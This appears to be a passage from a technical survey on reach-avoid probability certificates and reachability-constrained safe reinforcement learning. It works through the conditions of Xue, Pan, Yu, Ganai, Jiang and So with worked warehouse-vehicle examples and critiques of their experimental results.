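*Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (Xue, 2024) begins with an undiscounted equation for a function v that equals 1 in the target set, 0 in the failure set, and its own expected next value everywhere else. The true reach-avoid probability solves this equation, but other functions may solve it too. For the vehicle locked in its parking bay, the equation is v = v, so v = 1 is a solution although the vehicle never arrives. Xue shows that the bounded solution is unique if, from every safe state outside the target, the system almost surely enters the target or the failure set in finite time. The locked vehicle does not meet this assumption, but a system with a bounded safe set and Gaussian noise does, because a disturbance eventually pushes it out of the safe set.

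To do without the assumption, Xue discounts the next value:

v(x) = 1 in the target set, 0 in the failure set, and γ E[v(x′)] elsewhere

E is the expected value over everything random in the next step, with the policy held fixed. For γ below 1 this equation has exactly one bounded solution, which in the parking bay is 0. Following the equation forward in time shows what the solution measures. A run that arrives safely at step T contributes γ^T, and every other run contributes 0, so

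v(x) = E[γ^T; success]

where the notation means that unsuccessful runs count as 0 in the average. Since γ^T is at most 1, v never exceeds the reach-avoid probability P, and it tends to P as γ tends to 1. If the vehicle arrives at step 50 with probability 0.95, v is 0.575 at γ = 0.99 and 0.945 at γ = 0.9999.

A certificate can satisfy inequalities instead of solving the equation exactly. Xue's condition requires a function v that is bounded on the safe set, with v ≤ 1 in the target set, v ≤ 0 in the failure set, and v(x) ≤ γ E[v(x′)] elsewhere. Applying the last inequality n times shows that v(x) is at most the discounted probability of success within n steps, plus a remainder no larger than γⁿ times the bound on v. The remainder vanishes as n grows, so v(x) is at most E[γ^T; success] and therefore at most P.

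The function must be bounded for this to work. Suppose the vehicle drives forever along an endless empty aisle. A function equal to γ^(−n) in cell n satisfies the inequality and is positive everywhere, even though there is no target to reach.

The condition is also necessary, in a limited sense. If P is strictly above the threshold p at a starting state, some γ close enough to 1 makes the discounted solution at least p there. A function that meets the condition therefore exists. In the 50-step example, certifying 0.90 requires a γ of at least 0.9989, and certifying 0.94 requires about 0.9998. No γ below 1 certifies 0.95 itself. Xue notes that a single γ may not work for all starting states if there are infinitely many.

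Upper bounds on P are easier to certify than lower bounds because P is the smallest nonnegative solution of the undiscounted equation. Any other nonnegative solution is still an upper bound, though a looser one. A nonnegative function is an upper bound on P if it is at least 1 in the target set and, in the rest of the safe set, at least its expected next value. Xue gives a condition of this kind that is necessary and sufficient without discounting.

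### Other conditions for the same bound

*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares Xue's condition with four others. One of these uses two functions. The first gives an upper bound on the probability of ever leaving the safe set, and the second has an expected value that falls by a fixed amount at every step until the system reaches the target. This condition can certify a positive probability only if the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever, even though the task ends when the system reaches the target. That chance is 0 if the noise is Gaussian and the safe set is bounded.

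Two further conditions use reach-avoid supermartingales, functions whose expected value decreases on the way to the target. Both conditions require a region that the system can't leave under any disturbance, and many systems have no such region apart from the whole state space. Xue's condition requires neither permanent safety nor an inescapable region.

It is awkward to compute with, however, because it multiplies the unknown function by the unknown γ. Cao and colleagues suggest fixing γ near 1, which makes the search convex and so much easier to solve. The remaining condition avoids γ altogether. It requires v(x) ≤ E[v(x′)] and adds a second, bounded function w with

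v(x) ≤ E[w(x′)] − w(x)

In the locked parking bay, the right-hand side is 0, so v cannot be positive there. The second function therefore rules out the false solution without discounting. Xue proves that this condition is also necessary whenever P is strictly above the threshold.

Cao and colleagues tested the conditions on a polynomial system with two state variables and a disc as the safe set. With γ = 0.9999, polynomials of degree 8, 10 and 16 satisfied Xue's condition for thresholds of 0.15, 0.50 and 0.65 respectively. The condition that requires permanent safety failed at all three thresholds. A search with small neural networks, limited to ten rounds of training and checking, found no valid function for any condition they tried on this system, although the polynomials show that valid functions exist for Xue's condition.

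The paper also lists as open whether one γ can serve a whole set of starting states. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, reports that it can if the set is closed and bounded, P is strictly above the threshold at every state in it, and the system meets some continuity assumptions. The resulting function may have jumps, which polynomials and most neural networks approximate badly. Xue therefore uses a related condition with one extra constant, and proves that a continuous function, and even a polynomial, satisfies all its inequalities with room to spare. (Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, gives a continuous-time counterpart.)

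The discrete-time proof assumes that the next state is very unlikely to land in any very small region, uniformly over all current states. Noise with a bounded density is usually enough to satisfy this assumption. A deterministic system violates it because the next state is a single point. Since the continuous function satisfies the certificate conditions with some margin, a network close enough to it everywhere would also be a certificate, but the theorem does not imply that training will find such a network.

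### Why the indicator equation is hard to learn from

Pan and colleagues take the solution of Xue's discounted equation as their first example of a reach-avoid probability certificate (RAPC), but do not build their main algorithm on it. With this equation, as with a reward given only on arrival, an agent has nothing to learn from until a run succeeds. Before then, the function that is 0 at every state outside the target fits all the data perfectly. Crashing and waiting forever both have value 0, so an agent that is also trying to save battery may learn to stay near its starting point.

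Pan and colleagues note that learning γ together with v would make this worse. When γ is near 0, a v that is near 0 everywhere outside the target satisfies the equation, so the resulting lower bound is valid but useless.

They replace the indicator equation with a max-min equation for a fixed policy:

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ ℓ(x), γ E[V(x′)] } }

The failure margin g is M in the failure set and −M elsewhere, for some positive constant M. The target margin ℓ is −M in the target set and can take any bounded positive values elsewhere, such as a scaled distance to the dock. Apart from these boundary values, the equation differs from that of Li and colleagues only in averaging over next states instead of taking the best action and the worst disturbance.

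Pan and colleagues trained policies with both equations for the same number of iterations on four simulated tasks.

| Task | Runs that reached the target, indicator equation | Runs that reached the target, max-min equation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner (Safety HalfCheetah) | 43.9% | 79.9% |
| One-legged hopper (Safety Hopper) | 32.2% | 94.3% |
| Point robot (PointGoal) | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft (FixedWing) | 47.1% | 87.6% |

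They attribute the difference to the denser signal from letting ℓ vary between states. In the exact solution, though, ℓ matters only where the discounted next value is positive and larger than ℓ, which happens where failures outweigh successes. For a policy that neither arrives nor crashes, V is 0 everywhere, just as v is. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the value of +M for a crash, which separates crashing from waiting. The margin ℓ could also matter more early in training, when the network's values are still arbitrary. The comparison does not separate these effects.

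### The contraction and the lower bound

Pan and colleagues prove that the max-min equation has a single bounded solution by showing that its update is still a contraction when the next state is random. If two value functions differ by at most D at any state, their expected next values also differ by at most D, because an average of differences cannot exceed the largest one. Multiplying by γ reduces this bound to γD, and the minimum and maximum that follow cannot increase it, as in the deterministic case. The result applies to exact updates for a fixed policy.

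Their main theorem says that wherever V(x) is negative,

P(x) ≥ −V(x)/M

To see why, set v = −V/M. In the target set V is −M, so v is 1. In the failure set V is M, so v is −1, which is below 0 as Xue's condition requires. Everywhere else V is the smaller of ℓ(x) and γ E[V(x′)]. Since ℓ is positive there, V can be negative only if it equals γ E[V(x′)], so v(x) = γ E[v(x′)] wherever v(x) is positive, which is the remaining requirement of Xue's condition.

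Pan and colleagues prove the inequality only where V is not positive, but the theorem they cite requires it at every safe state outside the target. Where V is positive, the inequality can fail. For example, if ℓ(x) = 0.1, γ E[V(x′)] = 0.5 and M = 1, then v(x) = −0.1, which is larger than γ E[v(x′)] = −0.5. A corollary by Cao and colleagues closes this gap because it requires the inequality only where v is at least 0, provided that the system cannot leave the state space and v never exceeds 1. Pan and colleagues assume the first condition, and the second holds because V is never below −M.

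The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, which Pan and colleagues list as a limitation. A policy can meet the requirement while −V/M stays below p. For example, if a vehicle's last step takes it into the dock or into a worker with equal probability, V is 0 one step before the end and at every earlier state. The theorem then gives no positive bound for any γ, although P is 0.5. Xue's discounted solution approaches 0.5 as γ tends to 1.

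### What the bound loses on a 50-step trip

Pan and colleagues do not work through a numerical case, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose the vehicle drives for 49 steps without risk. At step 50 it enters the dock with probability 0.95 and hits a worker with probability 0.05. Let M be 1 and γ be 0.99. One step before the end,

V = 0.99 × (−0.95 + 0.05) = −0.891

Each earlier step multiplies the value by 0.99 again, so at the start V is −0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰ = −0.9 × 0.605 = −0.545. The theorem therefore certifies a success probability of at least 0.545, although the policy's actual success probability is 0.95.

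Counting a crash as +M, instead of 0 as in the indicator equation, lowers 0.95 to 0.90, and discounting lowers it further to 0.545. A larger γ, such as the 0.999 that Pan and colleagues use in their experiments, reduces only the loss from discounting.

| γ | Xue's discounted solution | Certified bound −V/M | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.575 | 0.545 | 0.95 |
| 0.999 | 0.904 | 0.856 | 0.95 |
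| 0.9999 | 0.945 | 0.896 | 0.95 |

The loss from crashes also depends on when the random event that determines the outcome occurs. Suppose the vehicle takes one of two aisles at random in the first step, and 5% of the time it takes an aisle in which a crash at step 50 is certain. Let ℓ be 0.1 everywhere outside the target. The probability of success and the arrival time are the same as before, but ℓ now caps V at 0.1 in that aisle, so those runs lower the average much less, and the bound at γ = 0.99 is 0.572.

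### Undoing the discount

To correct for discounting, Pan and colleagues define the compensation factor φ as the average of γ^T over successful runs:

φ(x) = E[γ^T | success]

Their normalised estimate of the success probability is −V/(Mφ). In the first version of the 50-step trip, φ is 0.605, so the estimate is 0.545/0.605 = 0.90, and this estimate is the same for every γ. It no longer depends on the length of the trip, but counting crashes at +M still lowers it.

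The factor φ has to be the average of γ^T over successful runs. If half of these runs take 10 steps and half take 200, φ at γ = 0.99 is 0.519. Raising γ to the mean arrival time of 105 steps would instead give 0.348, and dividing by that would make the estimate about 50% too large.

Pan and colleagues derive the estimate from an approximation, V ≈ −MφP, which considers only the successful runs, and they say that it is not a certified bound. With exact V and exact φ, however, it can't exceed P. Their paper does not include the proof, but it takes only a few lines. Let u(x) = E[γ^T; success], which equals φP. Start value iteration from V = 0, so that −V/M is 0 and therefore at most u. Each update preserves the inequality:

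- In the target set, −V/M and u are both 1.
- In the failure set, −V/M is negative and u is 0.
- Elsewhere, if the new value is ℓ(x), then −V/M is negative and u is not.
- If the new value is γ E[V(x′)], then −V/M is γ times the expected next value of −V/M. This is at most γ E[u(x′)], which equals u(x).

The iteration converges to the exact V, so −V/M ≤ φP. Dividing by φ gives −V/(Mφ) ≤ P wherever success is possible. (Where it is impossible, φ is undefined.)

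Errors in the learned quantities can therefore make the estimate unreliable. If the learned φ is 20% too low in the 50-step example, it is 0.484 and the estimated probability is 1.125. If φ is more than 5.3% too low, the estimate exceeds the true probability of 0.95. The uncorrected bound −V/M does not depend on φ and remains valid as long as V is correct.

Such errors in φ could arise in several ways. No Bellman equation determines φ, so Pan and colleagues train a separate network on successful runs of the current policy. If a run reaches the goal at step T, the state it visited at step t gets the label γ^(T−t). States from which no run has yet succeeded have no labels, so the network only extrapolates there. Its learning rate is also a third of the policy's, so φ may lag behind changes in the policy. If the policy has just found a faster route, the old φ is too low and the estimate too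 high. If the policy has switched to a slower route that uses less battery, φ is too high and the estimate too low.

Dividing by φ also magnifies errors in V. On a trip of 500 steps at γ = 0.99, φ is 0.0066, and an error of 0.01 in V changes the estimate by 1.5. At γ = 0.999, φ is 0.606 and the same error changes it by 0.016. The correction therefore works best when γ is close enough to 1 for the length of the trip.

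### Training on single samples

The theorem concerns an equation that averages the next values before applying the minimum and maximum. An agent that learns from experience sees one next state at a time. The training target of Pan and colleagues applies the minimum and maximum to that single sample, and the network learns the average of the results. The two orders can give different results. Suppose the discounted next value is −0.9 or +0.9 with equal probability, and ℓ is 0.1. Averaging first gives 0, and the minimum of 0 and 0.1 is 0. Applying the minimum first gives −0.9 or 0.1, which average −0.4.

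The average of the minima is never above the minimum of the averages, so training on single samples has a lower, more optimistic target. The lower bound still holds, by the induction above with one change. For each sample, the new −V/M is either negative or γ times the old −V/M at the next state, and in both cases it is at most γu(x′). Averaging over the samples gives at most u(x). In the small example, if −0.9 stands for certain arrival at the next step (with γ = 0.9 and M = 1) and +0.9 for a certain crash, u is 0.45, which is still above 0.4.

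The sampled version gives a tighter certificate. With ℓ = 0.1, it certifies 0.572 on the 50-step trip at γ = 0.99, whether chance decides the outcome in the first step or the last. As ℓ outside the target shrinks towards 0, the solution approaches that of the indicator equation, because crashes affect it less. A designer who wants a tight bound would therefore choose a small ℓ, but would lose some of the signal that ℓ was meant to provide. These results hold for the exact solution of the sampled equation, which a trained network only approximates.

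### The test on FrozenLake

Pan and colleagues compared estimated probabilities of success with the true ones on FrozenLake, a small grid world in which the agent must cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole. The aim was to maximise the probability of arriving safely, with no cost to minimise. They report that dividing by φ to correct for the discount made the estimate substantially less conservative and better calibrated.

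The FrozenLake comparison is good evidence that a network can learn a useful φ on a small problem, but it used the indicator equation. The exact solution of that equation is φP, so dividing it by the exact φ gives P, and any discrepancy comes from learning. With the max-min equation, the estimate would also include the loss from counting crashes at +M, which was 0.05 in the 50-step example and grows with the crash probability. Pan and colleagues use the max-min equation on the larger tasks, and the comparison measures neither this loss nor the accuracy of φ on those tasks.

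## Feasible sets as constraints during training

A training algorithm can maximize reward subject to the constraint that a safety value stays on the safe side of zero. Most such work uses the avoid value rather than a reach-avoid value, so the constraint requires the vehicle to stay out of the failure set forever, and the dock appears only in the reward. The earliest methods also assume a deterministic system.

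### Three sets of states

Suppose the warehouse vehicle is again heading for a shelf at a fixed speed with no room to turn, and the failure margin g is still 0.5 minus the distance in metres. With full braking the vehicle needs 4 metres to stop, but under the current policy it brakes gently and needs 6.

| Distance to the shelf | Violates the constraint now | Current policy stays safe | Some policy stays safe |
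|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | yes | no | no |
| 3 m | no | no | no |
| 5 m | no | no | yes |
| 8 m | no | yes | yes |

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) defines a set for each of these distinctions. The safe set contains the states that don't currently violate the constraint, which here are those at least 0.5 metres from the shelf. The feasible set of a policy contains the states from which that policy never violates the constraint. For the gentle policy, these are the states at least 6.5 metres away. The largest feasible set contains the states from which at least one policy never violates the constraint, which here are those at least 4.5 metres away. Every policy's feasible set lies inside the largest feasible set, which lies inside the safe set.

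An algorithm that checks only the safe set accepts the vehicle at 3 metres, which is certain to crash. If the algorithm instead relies on the feasible set of the current policy, it rejects the vehicle at 5 metres, even though harder braking would save it.

The margin g is enough to identify the safe set. The feasible set of a policy requires that policy's own avoid value, which satisfies

V(x) = max{ g(x), V(x′) }

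where x′ is the state to which the policy leads. There is no minimum over actions, because the policy has already chosen one. The feasible set consists of the states where V is at most 0. Putting the minimum back gives the largest feasible set, but the policy that goes with it always takes the safest action and ignores the reward. Yu and colleagues point out that the safest action is necessary only at the edge of the feasible set. A vehicle 30 metres from the shelf gains nothing by braking.

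### A constraint and a multiplier for every state

Suppose the constraint requires V(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state. If one of these states is 3 metres from the shelf, no policy can meet the requirement, so the problem has no solution, however well a policy does from the other states. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) gives this as a reason for dividing the problem in two, as Yu and colleagues did in Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL). From starting states inside the largest feasible set, the policy should maximise the return subject to V(x) ≤ 0. From all others, it should minimise the worst violation.

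A single Lagrange multiplier cannot enforce this. If V is −0.4 at one starting state and +0.4 at another, the average is 0, so a multiplier that responds to the average stays where it is while the second state fails. Each state needs its own multiplier, and with continuous states there are infinitely many. RCRL therefore trains a network λ(x) that takes the state as input, an idea from earlier work by Ma and colleagues. With R(x) for the expected return, the policy tries to lower, and the multiplier network to raise, the average over starting states of

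−R(x) + λ(x) V(x)

At a feasible state, λ(x) rises until the policy meets the constraint, and then it can fall. At an infeasible state, it keeps rising. The vehicle 3 metres from the shelf hits the shelf whatever it does, so its violation stays at 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, λ gains 0.05 per update and reaches 50 after 1,000 updates and 500 after 10,000. RCRL caps λ at a large value to keep the objective finite.

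This growth is also useful because the algorithm doesn't know the largest feasible set in advance. When λ is 50, reducing the violation by 0.01 counts as much as a gain of 0.5 in return. The policy therefore mostly ignores the reward at that state, as the divided problem requires. Yu and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same best policy in the limit of an infinite cap on λ, if each has a unique solution.

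The two value functions must learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier λ slowest, and the convergence proof relies on this ordering. If λ moved faster than the policy, it would also become large at 5 metres, where the policy has not yet learned to brake hard. In one experiment, the initial learning rates are 0.0001 for the value functions, 0.00002 for the policy and 0.0000006 for the multiplier.

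The argument for the multiplier assumes that λ is stored as a table, with a separate entry for each state. If a network represents λ instead, raising it at 3 metres can also raise it at 5 metres. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the usual update makes multiplier networks oscillate severely, and that the remedies used for single multipliers are inadequate for these networks. Its method computes a target for the multiplier and fits the network to it by regression. The paper proves that the multipliers converge and reports better safety and return than existing methods.

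However, a steadier multiplier cannot correct a wrong value. RCRL trains V with the averaged avoid equation at γ = 0.99, so, as in the corridor, V can be negative at a state from which a distant crash is certain. The multiplier λ then falls at that state.

### What RCRL achieved in tests

Yu and colleagues first checked the learned set on a double integrator whose acceleration is limited to 0.5 and whose position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5. A mass moving at speed 2 needs 4 units to stop, so its state is infeasible if the position limit ahead is less than 4 units away. On a plot, the learned set closely matched the largest feasible set from a numerical solver.

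The second test was a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. It had to follow a circle of radius 1 centred at height 1 while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5. The top and bottom of the circle lie outside this band, so perfect tracking violates the constraint. RCRL's average violations over five training runs fell to zero, and it tracked the circle accurately inside the band. A method with a limit on expected cost and one with a fixed penalty both achieved higher returns by leaving the band. A method based on a barrier function caused no violations but flew horizontally instead of following the circle.

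Each evaluation used four starting positions, and the drone could stay safe at any of them by hovering. The violation rate is therefore weak evidence of how safe the drone is at the edge of the feasible set, where it is already moving fast towards a limit.

In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, robots with up to 112 sensor and state inputs had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles. RCRL had the lowest violation rates, and its returns were comparable to or better than those of the barrier-type methods. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that RCRL causes more violations early in training because it explores the edge of the feasible set.

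### RESPO: a learned probability of violation

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that RCRL assumes a deterministic system and policy, and that outside the feasible set it considers only the worst violation. Suppose the vehicle must pass 0.1 metres from a shelf to get out of a tight spot, which is a violation of 0.4. If it then stays 0.2 metres from the shelves forever, each later violation is 0.3 and the maximum does not change, so RCRL gives the vehicle no incentive to return to safety.

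Ganai and colleagues' method, Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO), replaces the worst violation with C, the expected discounted sum of safety costs. The cost is positive in the failure set and zero elsewhere, so C is 0 only if the policy never enters the failure set. They prove that, in deterministic systems, if some policy can return to its feasible set in finitely many steps, the policy with the lowest C also returns, provided the discount factor γ is close enough to 1.

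How close γ must be to 1 depends on the costs. Suppose returning incurs a cost of 1 per step for five steps, while staying outside incurs a cost of 0.1 at every tenth step forever. At γ = 0.99, the discounted cost is 4.90 for returning and 0.95 for staying outside, so the lowest-cost policy never returns. At γ = 0.999, these costs are 4.99 and 9.95, so the lowest-cost policy returns.

To handle randomness, RESPO learns a function p that estimates the probability of ever entering the failure set. Its training target is

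p(x) = max{ 1 if x is in the failure set and 0 otherwise, γ p(x′) }

Discounting again makes distant danger look smaller. At γ = 0.99, a certain violation 69 steps away gives p = 0.5. The policy then maximises the average over starting states of

(1 − p)(R − λC) − pC

This equals the return minus λ times the cost where p is 0, and depends only on the cost where p is 1. In between, the weight of the cost relative to the return is λ + p/(1 − p). If λ is 5, this weight is 6 at p = 0.5, 14 at p = 0.9 and 104 at p = 0.99. The function p therefore replaces RCRL's multiplier network, so λ can be a single number.

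RESPO requires C to be 0 at feasible states and raises λ in proportion to C(1 − p). Neither factor can be negative, so with exact values λ never falls. If chance makes some cost unavoidable, as it does among unpredictable workers, λ eventually reaches its cap. RESPO gives λ the lowest learning rate, which delays this.

Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with seven safe methods, including RCRL, on six simulated tasks with up to 76 observed quantities. They present the results mainly as training curves:

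- RESPO generally earned the highest reward of the safe methods, with low costs. On a two-legged runner it had no violations.
- On PointButton, where a robot must press the right buttons while avoiding moving objects, RCRL earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations.
- On the other tasks, RCRL often went to one extreme, with high reward and high cost when steering a ball, and low reward and low cost when driving a car to a goal.

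The last result is less favourable to RCRL than its original tests. The policies and some of the environments here were random, which RCRL was not designed for.

In another task, two drones had to fly through a tunnel one at a time without hitting the walls. They had to stay more than 0.5 metres apart and, if possible, within 0.8 metres of each other so they could communicate. Drones trained with RESPO never hit the walls and usually kept the right distance, while drones trained with the other methods collided with them.

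Two variants help show which parts of RESPO matter. When Ganai and colleagues kept p but went back to using the worst violation, costs were very high. When they used an ordinary Lagrangian method with a cost limit of 0, it produced few violations but earned almost no reward. This method has the same one-way multiplier as RESPO but lacks p, which exempts infeasible states.

### A feasible set that depends on the policy it steers

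RESPO's objective requires the violation probability of the safest policy, since this determines whether a state can be made safe. But p, the learned estimate of this probability, is trained on runs of the current policy, and it also determines whether that policy is optimized for reward or safety. For example, a vehicle that has not yet learned to brake crashes when it starts 5 metres from an obstacle, so p marks that state as infeasible even if braking would prevent the crash. Ganai and colleagues argue that training corrects such errors, both when feasible states are marked infeasible and when infeasible states are marked feasible.

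If p is too high at a feasible state, training mainly reduces the cost there. At 5 metres, the policy learns to brake fully, the violations stop, p falls and the policy can optimise for reward again. Until then, the policy earns less reward but is no less safe. This correction requires the vehicle to keep visiting the state. If it learns to avoid the whole aisle, it collects no new data there and p can stay too high.

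If p is too low at an infeasible state, such as 3 metres from the shelf, the policy still pursues reward there. Its runs end in violations, which push p up. This correction also works, but it requires crashes, which are acceptable in a simulator but not in a warehouse. If only one run in a hundred from some state leads to a violation, the correction will also be slow. Until it is complete, violations from this state keep raising the single λ, which makes the policy more cautious everywhere.

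The argument depends on the policy learning faster than p, so that p describes a policy that has already had time to become safe, and on p learning faster than λ. Ganai and colleagues tested this by changing the learning rate of p. With a higher rate, p followed the current policy too closely, and with a lower rate, they explain, λ can become very large before p has settled. Both changes produced cautious policies that earned less reward.

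### Using a second policy to define the set

*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a different approach, Distributional Reachability Policy Optimization (DRPO), which trains two policies. The main policy is trained to pursue reward, while a shield policy is trained only to keep the worst violation low. DRPO checks whether the shield policy could keep the system safe after the main policy's next action. At 5 metres, the state still counts as feasible if the shield policy has learned to brake, even if the main policy drives poorly.

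With exact values and a deterministic system, this one-step condition is enough. If the shield policy can stay safe after the main policy's action, the next state is also feasible, and the same argument applies there. The main policy therefore never has to leave the shield policy's feasible set. The reward no longer distorts this set, but the shield policy must be learned too and may be bad at first.

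DRPO also allows for errors in its picture of the world. It trains five models of how the system moves and uses them to simulate short runs of ten steps. The models disagree, so the worst violation after an action becomes a distribution. DRPO approximates this distribution by a normal one with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and requires

μ + kσ ≤ 0

For k = 1, 2 and 3, this covers 84.1%, 97.7% and 99.9% of the distribution. If μ is −0.3 and σ is 0.2, the action passes with k = 1 and fails with k = 2. These percentages hold only if the normal distribution fits well and the models' disagreement reflects their real errors, and they are not measured rates of safe runs.

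During training, the shield policy's action replaces any action that fails the test. During evaluation, DRPO tests mixtures of the two actions in steps of one tenth and uses the passing mixture closest to the main policy's action.

Yu and colleagues tested DRPO on a cart-pole task, the drone task and two navigation tasks, with five random seeds each. It had fewer violations during training than all seven methods in the comparison, including a version of RCRL, though its return was sometimes slightly lower. They also compared the two ways of defining the set on one of the navigation tasks. Violations were similar, but the policy earned more reward when the set came from the shield policy than from the current policy.

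Another test showed a weakness of the cap on λ. With the uncertainty margin but without the shield policy, DRPO still produced some policies that violated the constraint at times. Yu and colleagues attribute this to states where the violation is just above 0. If the cap is 50 and the violation is 0.001, the penalty is at most 0.05, which a small gain in reward can outweigh. The shield policy solves this problem because it responds to the sign of the value, regardless of its size.

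### Emergency driving with a set learned in advance

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the circularity by learning the feasible set first and keeping it fixed while the policy trains. The task is to steer around a stationary obstacle on a slippery road and return to the lane. On a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a car needs about 17 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and about 38 metres from 15, so distance alone is a poor measure of safety. A sharp turn can also make the car skid. The failure margin therefore combines the distance to the obstacle with a measure of the car's stability.

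Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in a production car. Jiang and colleagues mirrored and shifted the data to get about 4.4 million transitions, with collisions in about 35% of the trajectories, and trained a discounted avoid value on them with γ = 0.99. In plots, the region from which the car cannot avoid a violation grew mainly in front of the obstacle as speed increased, as expected from the stopping distances.

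The drivers tried only some of the possible actions, and a network can badly misjudge the rest. Jiang and colleagues therefore fit a value weighted towards the best recorded actions, instead of taking the minimum over all actions. They give a weight of 0.8 to actions safer than the current estimate and 0.2 to riskier ones. If a state has two equally common actions with values −0.05 and 0.4, the fitted value is 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the state counts as unsafe although one recorded action was safe. This error is cautious, unlike the one from discounting. Their theory also assumes the worst possible disturbance, but the training target uses the recorded next state, so it doesn't include that worst case.

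The policy then trains in a simulator with a safety cost that is 0 inside the learned set and rises to 1 outside it. The expected discounted sum of these costs must stay below 1. This is an ordinary constrained Markov decision process with one Lagrange multiplier and a cost that accounts for future safety. The constraint lets the policy leave the set occasionally, which RCRL would not allow because it imposes its constraint at every state.

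Jiang and colleagues compared three versions. One replaces the learned value in the cost with the current margin g, and another replaces their PID controller for the multiplier with the standard update. They averaged the results over ten random seeds.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the goal | Highest learned avoid value | Mean steering angle (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
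| Learned set, PID multiplier | 100% | 100% | −0.019 | 0.093 |
| Present margin, PID multiplier | 100% | 70% | −0.001 | 0.103 |
| Learned set, standard multiplier | 100% | 90% | −0.017 | 0.115 |

All three methods avoided every collision, so the test provides no evidence that the learned set prevents crashes. The methods differed in how often they reached the goal, which also required the car to stay on the road and not turn too far. Looking ahead seems to have helped, although a single seed could account for the difference between 90% and 100%. The highest avoid value is weaker evidence, because it comes from the same network that supplied the cost for two of the three policies.

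The learned policy also drove the real car, at about 15 metres per second with electronic stability control switched off. In the one reported comparison, a conventional planner with a predictive controller also avoided the obstacle, but less smoothly. Compared with this conventional method, the learned policy reduced the peak sideways speed from 1.24 to 0.67 metres per second, the peak turning rate from 32.1 to 15.5 degrees per second, and the largest steering angle from 11.25 to 4.96 degrees. This shows that the policy can work outside the simulator, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it would fail.

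### Training entirely from recorded data

Jiang and colleagues used recordings only for the feasible set. Other researchers also train the policy from recordings, which avoids new crashes. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines the largest feasible set through the optimal avoid value and maximises the return inside it, subject to the constraint at every state. *Safe Score Matching* credits FISOR (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) with bringing RCRL's divided problem to recorded data. *Safe Score Matching* applies the same division to policies that learn by acting and generate actions by gradually removing noise.

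The largest feasible set does not depend on the policy in training, so there is no circularity. But the correction that RESPO relies on is also lost, because no new crash will reveal when the network misclassifies an infeasible state as feasible. So the recordings have to contain enough information about danger from the start.

Recorded data often contain few safety violations, because people who operate real machines try not to crash them. Suppose every recording in the warehouse shows a vehicle that brakes in time. Every recorded state is then feasible, since a driver stayed safe from it. But the recordings contain no example of braking too late, so a network trained on them can assign a negative avoid value to any action, marking it as safe. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data* (2026) addresses this shortage of violations,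 using the optimal avoid value to decide which recorded states are feasible. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) combines reachability analysis with deliberately pessimistic estimates made using a generative model. Pessimism lowers the risk of accepting dangerous actions that the drivers never tried, but it can also exclude safe ones they never tried.

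## Minimising cost under a reach-avoid constraint

The warehouse vehicle can satisfy a safety-only constraint by staying parked, so methods built on avoid values need a reward for reaching the dock. If the constraint also requires arrival, that reward is unnecessary, and the objective can be to minimise battery use. RC-PPO (2024) takes this approach for deterministic systems. RAPCPO (2026) takes it for stochastic systems, relying on the lower bound −V/M and the compensation factor φ.

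### A budget carried as part of the state

So and colleagues built Reach Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization (RC-PPO) around a cost budget. They add two entries to the vehicle's state. The flag y is −1 until the vehicle enters the failure set and +1 from then on. The number z is the remaining budget, which starts at z₀ and falls at every step by the battery used. A new target margin covers arrival, safety and budget together:

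m(x, y, z) = max{ ℓ(x), C·y, −z }

Here C is a positive constant. The new margin is at most 0 only if the vehicle is in the target set, has never entered the failure set and has not overspent. The task has become a pure reaching problem, so its Bellman equation needs no outer maximum:

V(x, y, z) = min{ m(x, y, z), V(x′, y′, z′) }

Suppose the vehicle reaches the dock without a collision in three steps, which use 5, 4 and 3 units of battery. Let ℓ be 5, 3, 1 and −1 at the four successive states, and let C be 5.

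| Starting budget | Budget left at the dock | New margin at the dock | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest budget with a value of at most 0 is 12, which is the cost of the trip. More generally, So and colleagues show that minimising cost from a given start is the same as finding the smallest z₀ for which some policy achieves V ≤ 0. In the example with A and B, where the weighted sum and the single cost limit both failed, the search returns 10 at A and 30 at B, and the policy goes left from both. In effect, the method finds a separate cost limit for every starting state. Someone setting those limits by hand would already need to know the lowest-cost route to the goal from each state.

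Training has two phases. In the first, one policy network and one value network take z as an extra input, and the algorithm draws a random z₀ at the start of each run so that the networks learn to handle all budgets at once. It updates them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. Because the equation above is not a contraction, RC-PPO trains on a discounted version, using the same averaging as Hsu and colleagues.

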